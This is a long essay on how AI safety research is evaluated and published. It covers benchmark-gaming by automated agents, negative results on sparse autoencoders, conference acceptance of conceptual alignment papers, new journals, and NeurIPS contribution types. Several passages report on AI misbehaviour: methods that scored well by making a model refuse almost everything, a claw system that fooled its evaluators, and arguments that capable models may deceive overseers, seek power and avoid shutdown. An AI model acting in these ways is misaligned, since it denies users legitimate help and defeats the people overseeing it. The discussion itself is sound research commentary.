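In the same study, methods developed on a single benchmark did little to improve results on others. The researchers gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on one it hadn't seen, and it made the model worse on another (−11.9%). Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference on average on the other tests. Some methods the researchers rejected had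 raised their scores by making the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

Conference papers often resemble these single-benchmark runs. Reviewers who want to know whether a gain will last would do better to ask for a test the authors didn't choose than for another baseline on the existing one. The highest scores may also matter least. In the audits for deception, the top-ranked method did no better than one from the middle of the ranking. For prompt injection, a method from the middle improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the top-ranked method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked only four methods for each of these two failures and treat the pattern as an open question. If it holds, the last few points that make a good method state-of-the-art add very little safety.

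Agents also cost less than the human researchers, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with $150 an hour in pay. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. A team has at least 98 days between one conference deadline and the next in the current calendar, enough for dozens of such searches.

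This weakens the case for accepting a paper whose only contribution is another gain on a familiar benchmark. Such a gain used to show at least that someone had found an idea others had missed. Reviewers could now reasonably treat an automated search as a baseline and ask what the paper's method adds. An explanation of why a method works would still be worth publishing, as would a finding about where it fails. The single-benchmark experiments, for example, are negative results and probably the most useful part of the study for other researchers.

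The effect of easier benchmark gains on researchers' choices is less clear. If reviewers stop being impressed by them, doctoral students will have more reason to work on questions that have no benchmark. But reviewers may take years to adjust, and until then the same tools let authors produce more of the usual benchmark papers before every deadline. The agents can also make the field even more lopsided, because they need a score to optimize and, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, new or rare failures don't have one.

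The use of small models is a limitation, though it may be temporary. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 found its own training examples, but people had chosen which ten failures to look for.

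## Negative results on sparse autoencoders

Anthropic reported its single-benchmark failures in a paper about a success. Failures are harder to publish on their own. In early 2025, several groups found that sparse autoencoders, then one of the most popular tools for studying the internals of language models, did worse than much simpler methods. Two of these findings appeared in ICML papers, and a third, from Google DeepMind, appeared in a forum post.

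### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers learn little from reading the numbers one at a time, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model gives each concept a direction, meaning a particular mix of all the numbers. The model can then store far more concepts than there are numbers in the list, as long as each piece of text involves only a few concepts.

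A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from h:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in h is a latent, with its own direction in W₂. In the basic version, training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

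loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the latents, multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose, so every active latent increases the loss. The researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a latent and writes a label for it.

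Suppose an activation is (4, 3) and an SAE has three latents. "Bridges" has the direction (1, 0), "San Francisco" has (0, 1), and "Golden Gate Bridge" has (0.8, 0.6). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly with 4 of the first latent and 3 of the second, or with 5 of the third. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the third latent. The "bridges" latent then does not activate on a text about a bridge, which researchers call feature absorption. Absorption matters for safety because someone watching a "deception" latent could miss a kind of deception that has its own latent.

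### Better proxies and mixed results

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers mostly compared SAEs by two proxies. One is sparsity, measured by L0, the average number of latents active at a time. The other is how much of the model's performance survives when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstructions:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal error in predicting text, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is its error with the activations set to zero. If these are 2, 2.5 and 12, the SAE recovers (2.5 − 12) / (2 − 12), or 95%. A new design counted as an improvement if it recovered more at the same L0.

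Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE could score perfectly on both proxies, sparsity and reconstruction, and still be useless. With unlimited latents, it could use a different latent for every possible activation. L0 would be 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but we would learn nothing about the model.

In a 2025 ICML paper, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether real SAEs had a milder form of this problem. They trained more than 200 SAEs in seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One measure tests whether researchers can change a single fact without disturbing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

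Better proxy scores didn't reliably mean better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts in nested groups, did slightly worse than the leading designs on the proxies but best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Adding latents generally improved loss recovered but made absorption worse. A team that relied on the proxies would have rejected the most promising design and might have made its own SAEs larger to improve loss recovered, without noticing the worse absorption.

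Some of the new measures have also turned out to be poor proxies. David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, later audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin found that two could give an SAE a lower score the longer it trained, and advised against using either. Both were among the five measures that had favoured Matryoshka SAEs, which weakens the case for that design, but the warning about the original proxies still holds.

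### Google DeepMind's test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of them. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that SAEs should already make some useful task easier if they are ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that fakes good behaviour.

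The team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in chatbot prompts. It used 4,046 prompts for training, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request to repeat a harmful sentence in capital letters.

The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The SAE versions could use only one or a few latents. The team expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

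The linear probe generalised better than the classifiers built on SAE latents. The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

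The SAEs had discarded relevant information, which was part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's AUROC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048. With the SAEs that the team had trained further, it fell by 0.039.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before the final comparison, which also kept the linear probe from learning the same false clue. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the fix slightly favoured the probe.

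The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority but keep using them as one tool among several. It would turn to other topics, such as studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. One team member later explained in the comments that the decision was based on several failed applications and known defects as well as the harmful-intent test.

The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, where the team had been publishing progress updates. In an earlier update, the Google DeepMind team had also collected negative results and other work that didn't yet meet its bar for a paper. Smith and colleagues say the new material wasn't a good fit for a paper, but they thought others might benefit from a less formal version. They don't mention deadlines or reviewers. The post combines the harmful-intent test with loosely related notes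 on training SAEs, and one passage still has a "TODO" to add a cross-reference. Turning the post into a conference paper would have taken much more work.

### Two critical papers at ICML

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The other was to steer the model, which means making it include the concept in its answers. Anthropic had done this in 2024 by turning up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made a chatbot keep bringing up the bridge. In *AxBench*, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero.

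| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat SAEs on both tasks. It averages the activations separately for texts with and without the concept, then subtracts one average from the other. Even a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection.

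The two SAE rows show that bad labels explain much of the failure on detection but not on steering. When Wu and colleagues used examples instead of the published labels to find the best latent for each concept, detection improved greatly, but steering got slightly worse.

ICML accepted a second paper critical of SAEs that year. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets for classification tasks such as predicting whether a headline had made the front page. They looked for conditions that should favor SAEs: very little data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

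Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a set of ordinary methods improved test results. For each dataset, they used whichever method did best on separate validation data, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have overstated their performance. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAEs made test results slightly worse on average. The conclusion was the same when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or test data is unfamiliar, so in those cases the researchers compared SAEs directly with a standard classifier, and again found no overall advantage.

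The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. When both the SAE classifiers and the baseline used only the last token of a text (a word or part of one), the SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use the whole text but the baseline still used only the last token. Once the baseline could use the whole text too, they won on 8.7%.

In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but came to see that "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution". They also tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement from older to newer designs, although the newer ones had better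 proxy scores.

### Replies from defenders

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected in the comments under the post that the DeepMind experiment didn't test what SAEs are for. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce classifiers that cope better with unfamiliar data. On this view, the experiment refuted a guess about classifiers that use few concepts. The team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Both points seem fair, and Smith and colleagues say they are unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won.

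Another defence accepts the negative results but limits their scope. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper published at ICML in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues note that the failed tests all start from a concept somebody has already named. A linear probe can look for harmful intent only because people gave it examples. SAEs can help when nobody knows what to look for, such as when researchers want to know which features of a headline predict clicks. The question-mark latent fits this account. But SAEs also need to beat simpler methods at discovery, and it is less certain that they do. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by checking which words most strongly activated an ordinary classifier, though they considered SAEs more convenient.

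Other defenders went back to steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that most of the gap in AxBench closes if researchers choose latents by their effect on the model's output rather than by the texts that activate them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used tags from online forums to label latents and came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still fell short of prompting. They removed latents with little influence on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags. Their result therefore shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for every concept a user needs.

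The evidence against the usual tests of SAEs has grown. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. If the tests measured what an SAE had learned, these SAEs should have done badly, but they scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 on editing facts, compared with 0.72. The paper also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong features. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true features, three of four designs found only 7% to 9% of them while explaining 71% of the variation in the data.

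*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, takes a position close to that of Peng and colleagues. It recommends starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. SAEs are more attractive for exploring many questions with one set of latents. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, although most of the direct comparisons used small models that are now old. Research on SAEs has continued since the negative results, and the survey cites at least five papers on them from ICLR 2026 alone.

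### Why ICML took these failures

The two ICML papers critical of SAEs tested a method that many researchers were using, so its failure affected their plans, whereas few people would care that an obscure method had failed. Both papers also used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which gave reviewers less reason to suspect that the SAEs were badly made. Wu and colleagues call these SAEs the best available for Gemma models, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had helped to build them.

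Besides its negative result, AxBench offers a benchmark, a simple baseline that performs best, and a new method that beats other activation-steering methods. A reviewer who likes measured gains could have accepted it for those alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is better evidence that ICML welcomes negative results, because it does not present a new method as the winner. Its lasting contribution may be its 113 datasets. SAEBench later added a test built on them, which Chanin found to be the most reliable of the six tests in the audit.

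The DeepMind post tested a popular method and found a baseline that beat it, but on only one task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the post and the study of 113 datasets, which came out within weeks of each other and reached similar conclusions. The broader study went to ICML, while the post appeared on a forum. This suggests that the form of a negative result matters a good deal, but we can't tell how reviewers would have treated the post, because the team chose not to write it up as a paper.

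Many of the people working on SAEs read the forum, and the moderators of its sister site, LessWrong, highlighted the post partly because it reported negative results. Well-known researchers at a large company can count on such an audience and don't need another conference acceptance. A doctoral student who reported the same failure on a single task might get neither the readers nor an accepted paper.

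The number of unpublished failures is unknown. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. Few people may have tried, or many may have failed and moved on without publishing. Another commenter on the DeepMind post recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes detect concepts well but are no use for steering, which was published only as one figure in a paper about something else. Two years later, AxBench measured the same weakness: linear probes scored 0.940 for detection and 0.098 for steering.

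## Conceptual alignment papers and the journal planned for them

The AI Alignment Forum, where the Google DeepMind team published its failed experiment, also hosts a lot of conceptual work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. All three conferences now accept far more safety papers than they used to, including some well-known conceptual ones, although critics suspect that reviewers have driven conceptual work away.

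### What the conferences accept

A count published in 2026 covers the 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

| Conference year | Classed as AI safety | All accepted | Safety as a share of all |
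|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The exact figures depend on how the model separated safety from related topics. A paper on chatbots that invent facts, for example, might count as safety or as truthfulness. But a 25-fold rise in the share is too large for a few borderline papers to explain.

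The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7.0% |
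| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Eight other subfields | 206 | 8.8% |

Agent foundations is probably the most theoretical subfield on the list, and it has only 27 papers in eight years. That may not be a sign of bias, since two mostly experimental subfields have even fewer. There are nine papers on control, which means keeping a possibly misaligned model from doing damage, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. Both subjects are fairly new, and the model that classified the papers may have put some of theirs under a broader heading. The subfields also describe a paper's topic, not its type of contribution, so a conceptual paper could be in any row.

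A list of accepted papers can't show whether reviewers penalise conceptual work, because it leaves out the rejections. If the conferences received 100 conceptual safety papers and 3,000 others, and accepted a quarter of each, they would publish 25 conceptual papers and 750 others. They would publish about as many conceptual papers if they received 400 and accepted only 6% of them. The list would also look the same if, in the first case, another 300 authors had decided not to submit conceptual papers because they expected rejection.

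The mix may partly reflect who has joined the field. The people who did the count searched the papers' full text for links to safety organisations and funders on a list. They found one in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. The list was incomplete, so the true numbers are higher. Still, most of the growth seems to come from researchers outside specialist safety organisations. Many of them probably brought the methods they already used, which would increase the share of measurable work even if reviewers had no preference for it.

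### Conceptual papers that got in

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves theorems about when an AI agent does best by staying switched on. The paper uses Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards.

In a small invented example, an agent can accept shutdown, which ends the run, or continue to a junction that leads to three other end states. Each of the four end states has a different reward. For any arrangement of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's reward with that of each other end state in turn gives three arrangements that make continuing the best choice. Continuing is therefore optimal for three quarters of the possible arrangements, although none of them rewards survival as such. Turner and colleagues show that certain symmetries in an environment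 are enough to produce this tendency for most reward functions.

NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021 and made it a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers. The paper contributes a proof and reports no benchmark gain. Turner and colleagues had posted the first version in December 2019. The preprint's record lists no earlier rejection, but researchers seldom advertise rejections, so the two-year gap could reflect either a rejection or ordinary revision.

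A forum commenter who criticised the paper before NeurIPS accepted it noted that an early version had stated as a theorem that far-sighted optimal agents usually acquire resources. A later version stated this only as a conjecture. The commenter also warned people not to cite the paper as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk, because it dealt only with self-preservation.

Turner later became a harsher critic. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post on the same line of research. Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. By then Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had extended the theory to agents that don't act optimally, including some that learn from experience, and NeurIPS had accepted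 that paper too.

This looks like problem substitution without a benchmark. Theorems about optimal agents are easier to prove than theorems about the agents that training produces. A reviewer could check every step of such a proof and still not know whether the theorem applied to real systems.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that today's training methods could produce very capable systems that deceive people and seek power. They call it a position paper and write that it mainly offers conceptual analysis of existing findings. It has neither a theorem nor a new method, so it is a harder test of the critics' claim. ICLR accepted it for its 2024 conference.

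Their argument starts from the fact that companies train models partly on ratings from people, who can be fooled. In one experiment they cite, a system meant to grab a ball with a claw learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. A model that understood how people were checking its work could use such tricks only when nobody would notice.

Ngo and colleagues then argue that a model may learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterward. Their example is an agent that earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers later supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use. A much more capable model with a broad goal of its own would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown,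 and to hide this until training was over.

No current benchmark could settle an argument about systems that don't exist yet, and the accepted text includes much that could reassure a sceptical reader. One passage defends reasoning about things that nobody has yet observed clearly or formalised, and long endnotes justify individual claims. The paper also reports a small experiment in which a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. Ngo and colleagues posted the first version in August 2022 and revised it four times before the end of 2023. They may have added some of this material for reviewers, or because it made the paper better.

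These acceptances disprove the strongest version of the critics' claim, that conferences won't publish conceptual safety work at all. They don't show the odds for a typical conceptual paper, because these papers are much better known than most submissions. Some influential work also reached readers outside conferences. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which introduced the term "deceptive alignment", came out as a preprint and a series of forum posts. Such work affects a conference's acceptance rate only if its authors submit it.

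### A journal for alignment theory

Some researchers have decided that conceptual work needs its own venue. The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected papers. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations. Eight senior editors, whose backgrounds include machine learning, mathematics and neuroscience, make the scholarly decisions. The journal is part of the nonprofit Principles of Intelligence, and a pooled donor fund is paying for most of its first year.

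The Alignment Journal's founders accept that machine learning conferences publish some strong alignment research. But they argue that the conferences put too much emphasis on short-term capabilities and too little on long-term understanding, and that their reviewers are rushed, poorly motivated and drawn from too small a pool. They give no figures for this. The journal's managing editors have also conceded that the effects of the field's emphasis on state-of-the-art results are contentious and not yet well understood. The journal is therefore a response to the critics' complaint and not independent evidence for it.

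The founders chose a journal over a new conference mainly because they want to publish continuously and recruit reviewers from other disciplines. They think artificial deadlines motivate people but can make reviews sloppy. They still plan to use some deadlines, tied to periodic awards, to motivate authors.

To qualify, a paper must make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The contribution could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Reviewers judge whether the paper is correct, whether it improves understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. A better benchmark score generally doesn't count as insight.

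Editors will reject benchmark and dataset papers without review, along with papers on training techniques evaluated mainly by performance. They would reject a paper on Gatekeeper, the invented jailbreak filter, or on a set of harder prompts to test it. They will also reject position essays that don't make a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

The journal's editors want more negative results, including impossibility theorems and refutations of published work. But they will reject attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The 2018 retest of image defences might qualify, because it refuted published results and explained the flaw they shared. Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders probably wouldn't, at least as the team wrote it up. A researcher with a useful negative result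 but no theory would still need another venue.

Some conceptual work may also be too loose for the journal. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, an organiser replied that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing in fields with less objective criteria, and that even a slight perception of softness could hurt it early on. The scope now includes moral philosophy, but a journal that needs to earn a reputation has its own reason to prefer work that reviewers can check more easily, such as proofs rather than essays.

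In October, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and no published ones. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* is a good example of the papers submitted to it. Suppose a company has two AI reviewers approve another AI agent's actions. Each reviewer cares only about its own benefit, and the company's benefit from any action is the average of theirs. If each reviewer approves only actions that leave it at least as well off as a safe default would, then any action both approve also leaves the company at least as well off as the default would. The paper works out exactly when such a guarantee holds, including under rules that tolerate some disapproving votes. It also tests existing models as reviewers, but the theorem doesn't depend on those tests.

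### Paying reviewers

The new journal will pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 for each paper. Under one schedule the founders have suggested, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. Writing the reviewer abstract, a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, would earn another $300. For a 20-page paper, a standard review delivered a week early would pay $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, plus the abstract, would pay $1,500.

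Reviewers will stay anonymous while they discuss a paper, but the journal will normally publish their names if it accepts the paper. It will also show manuscripts publicly during review so that researchers can volunteer to review them. Volunteers could help conceptual papers in particular, because they are more likely to know the argument's background than reviewers assigned by a conference.

The founders tried a cheaper version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, where they offered up to $500 per reviewer and expected to spend about $850 per paper. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The founders couldn't tell how much of the early speed came from the money and how much from the conference's deadlines.

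They consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that rate, reviewing the 21,575 papers that NeurIPS received in 2025 would cost about $65 million. A small journal can afford such rates as long as donors support it, but large conferences would struggle to do the same. The pay also hasn't attracted enough reviewers yet. The four papers on the home page needed nine in total and had three, although the journal had only just opened to everyone.

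### Journals without a submission deadline

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has reviewed papers from across machine learning on a rolling basis since 2022. Its reviewers consider whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Under the journal's criteria, they should not reject a paper for failing to set a benchmark record. A paper with a modest, well-supported claim should therefore have a good chance of acceptance, even if its result is negative.

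This is a lower standard than the Alignment Journal's, which requires more than the possibility that someone might someday find a paper useful. Conceptual work is still hard to review under it. Reviewers may disagree about what would count as evidence for an argument about future AI, and requiring claims to match the evidence can't resolve that disagreement.

TMLR papers can also reach a conference audience. NeurIPS chose 64 of them for its 2026 journal track, compared with 16 from the Journal of Machine Learning Research and eight from the Annals of Statistics. The papers will be presented in December alongside the main track. At least one of the 64 is about security and presents a method for detecting poisoned training data. The journal track resembles Bengio's proposal to review papers at a journal first and present them at a conference later, though on a much smaller scale.

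The Reinforcement Learning Conference is now adopting that order. It used to have a single yearly deadline, but on 29 October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the conference's papers, began taking submissions all year round. The editors explain that when they assigned every reviewer at once, they often had to choose people who were available instead of people who knew the subject. Because every decision was due on the same day, they also couldn't give fair consideration to papers with a missing review or an unfinished discussion.

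The editors aim to decide on each paper within eight weeks, including three weeks for writing reviews. If they reject a paper without imposing a six-month wait, researchers can resubmit it once they have addressed every concern. A team whose probe failed on an unexpected kind of lie could take an extra month to find out why, without then having to wait for the next conference deadline.

Only papers accepted by about May 2027 can be presented at that year's conference, and the editors warn that a rush of submissions 8 to 10 weeks earlier could cause delays. A paper that misses the date can still be published in the next quarterly volume.

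New venues can also fail for lack of people to run them. Distill, an online journal known for its interactive explanations of machine learning, opened in 2017. It published interpretability research and some conceptual safety work, including a 2019 article by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell on why AI safety needs social scientists. In July 2021, its volunteer editors announced a one-year hiatus and said they might extend it indefinitely. They described burnout and had come to doubt that authors needed a journal for work they could publish themselves. Irving now advises the Alignment Journal, which pays its reviewers and operations staff and so may avoid the burnout. Conceptual alignment researchers may not need the journal, though, because they already have somewhere to publish.

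### Forums and outside readers

The founders of the Alignment Forum, which was set up in 2018, reasoned that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum promised much faster and more comprehensive peer review (quoted in an encyclopedia entry by Pablo, 2022). In the criticism of Turner's theorems, for example, a reader compared two versions of a long mathematical paper, found that a claim had become weaker, and said so publicly before the conference had made its decision.

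But nobody assigns reviewers on a forum. The Alignment Journal's founders complain that only the most popular posts there get much expert attention, and that universities give little credit for providing it. An important but obscure argument may get no serious reading, while even an obscure conference submission gets several reviews.

Forums may also be poor at judging work from outside their own community. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, has made this complaint about LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site. He helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person while working out what the person wants. NeurIPS published the paper in 2016. Hadfield-Menell meant the model as a precise language for describing alignment problems, but says people in the LessWrong community attacked it as a failed solution. He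 also described an economist who posted a theoretical result there, got objections to its assumptions instead of its logic, and gave up on the subject.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this account. He pointed to more than 100 posts on the site about the idea and argued that Hadfield-Menell's co-author Stuart Russell had publicly promoted it as something close to a solution. Hadfield-Menell had explained his view to many people in person but hadn't argued for it on the site. Lawrence Chan, one of Ngo's co-authors, agreed that the misreading was widespread and partly blamed academics, including himself, for never writing down what they had explained in conversation.

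One disputed case and an anonymous anecdote are weak evidence about forums in general, but the case shows that a paper can get a lot of attention without a fair review. Conference reviewers misread papers too, but authors can correct them in a rebuttal. On a forum, an author who finds the discussion hostile can leave, as the economist apparently did.

Conferences also put safety research in front of people who would never look for it on a forum. The forum post *You should go to ML conferences* gives a personal guess that conferences have two to three times as much relevant work on the safety of current kinds of AI as forums and other safety channels. It also recommends talking to authors at their posters, because they often know about negative results and obstacles that aren't in the paper. A reader can ask them whether some assumption makes the result irrelevant and get an answer in seconds.

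The same post estimates that conceptual research at the conferences lags one to five years behind the forums, and criticizes conference papers for almost never citing the forum posts that published the ideas first. The lag could exist because reviewers resist conceptual papers or because researchers have never heard of the forums. In the second case, conceptual researchers would gain most by submitting more of their work. The post suggests turning some forum posts into conference papers, especially those that explain the limits of safety methods other researchers are likely to try.

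## NeurIPS 2026 and its contribution types

In 2026, NeurIPS began requiring authors to choose one of five contribution types when submitting a paper to the main track. Two of them, Negative Results and Concept & Feasibility, cover the work that critics think reviewers reject.

### One form and five ways to read it

NeurIPS (2026) gives all reviewers the same form but tells them to interpret quality, clarity, significance and originality according to the paper's contribution type.

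| Type | Main contribution | What NeurIPS tells reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anything that doesn't fit below (most papers) | Apply the ordinary criteria |
| Theory | Proofs and mathematical analysis | Don't penalise a paper for having no experiments |
| Use-Inspired | An approach shaped by a real application | Expect unusual datasets, and check that people outside the conference have the need |
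| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea, too broad for one paper to validate | Set a high bar for significance and originality |
| Negative Results | Understanding a negative result | Set a high bar for significance and originality |

Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission. If authors submit the same paper under two types, the chairs reject it without review (a desk rejection). NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) also rules out moving a paper between tracks.

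NeurIPS asks for a high bar only in the last two types. A negative result could also be submitted under General, where reviewers should treat insights from evaluating existing methods as original, and the call encourages papers on the limits of such methods. Authors who choose the new types therefore accept a higher bar in exchange for written instructions telling reviewers not to raise certain objections.

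### A deception detector that failed

Suppose the two students who built the deception probe had found its weakness two months before the deadline and written their paper about that weakness. The probe detects 95% of the lies a model is instructed to tell and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. It flags only 7% of answers that mislead by leaving something out, so it hardly distinguishes them from honest ones.

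Those numbers alone would fail the quality criterion for Negative Results. NeurIPS asks for deeper analysis than the observation that an experiment turned out badly, either through proofs or through informed conjectures and careful experiments. The students suspect that their probe detects the instruction to lie rather than the deception itself. To test this, they tell the model to answer falsely only when a question is about geography, and then ask it about history. The model answers honestly, yet the probe flags 70% of the answers. With that result, the paper explains the failure and should meet the quality criterion.

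It would still fail on significance, because nobody except the students uses their probe. NeurIPS wants a result that changes how researchers approach an important question. If the students tested three published detectors trained on the same kind of lie and all three failed in the same way, the result would matter to anyone planning to monitor a model with such a detector. They wouldn't have to build a better detector, since NeurIPS explicitly lets authors leave the remedy to future work.

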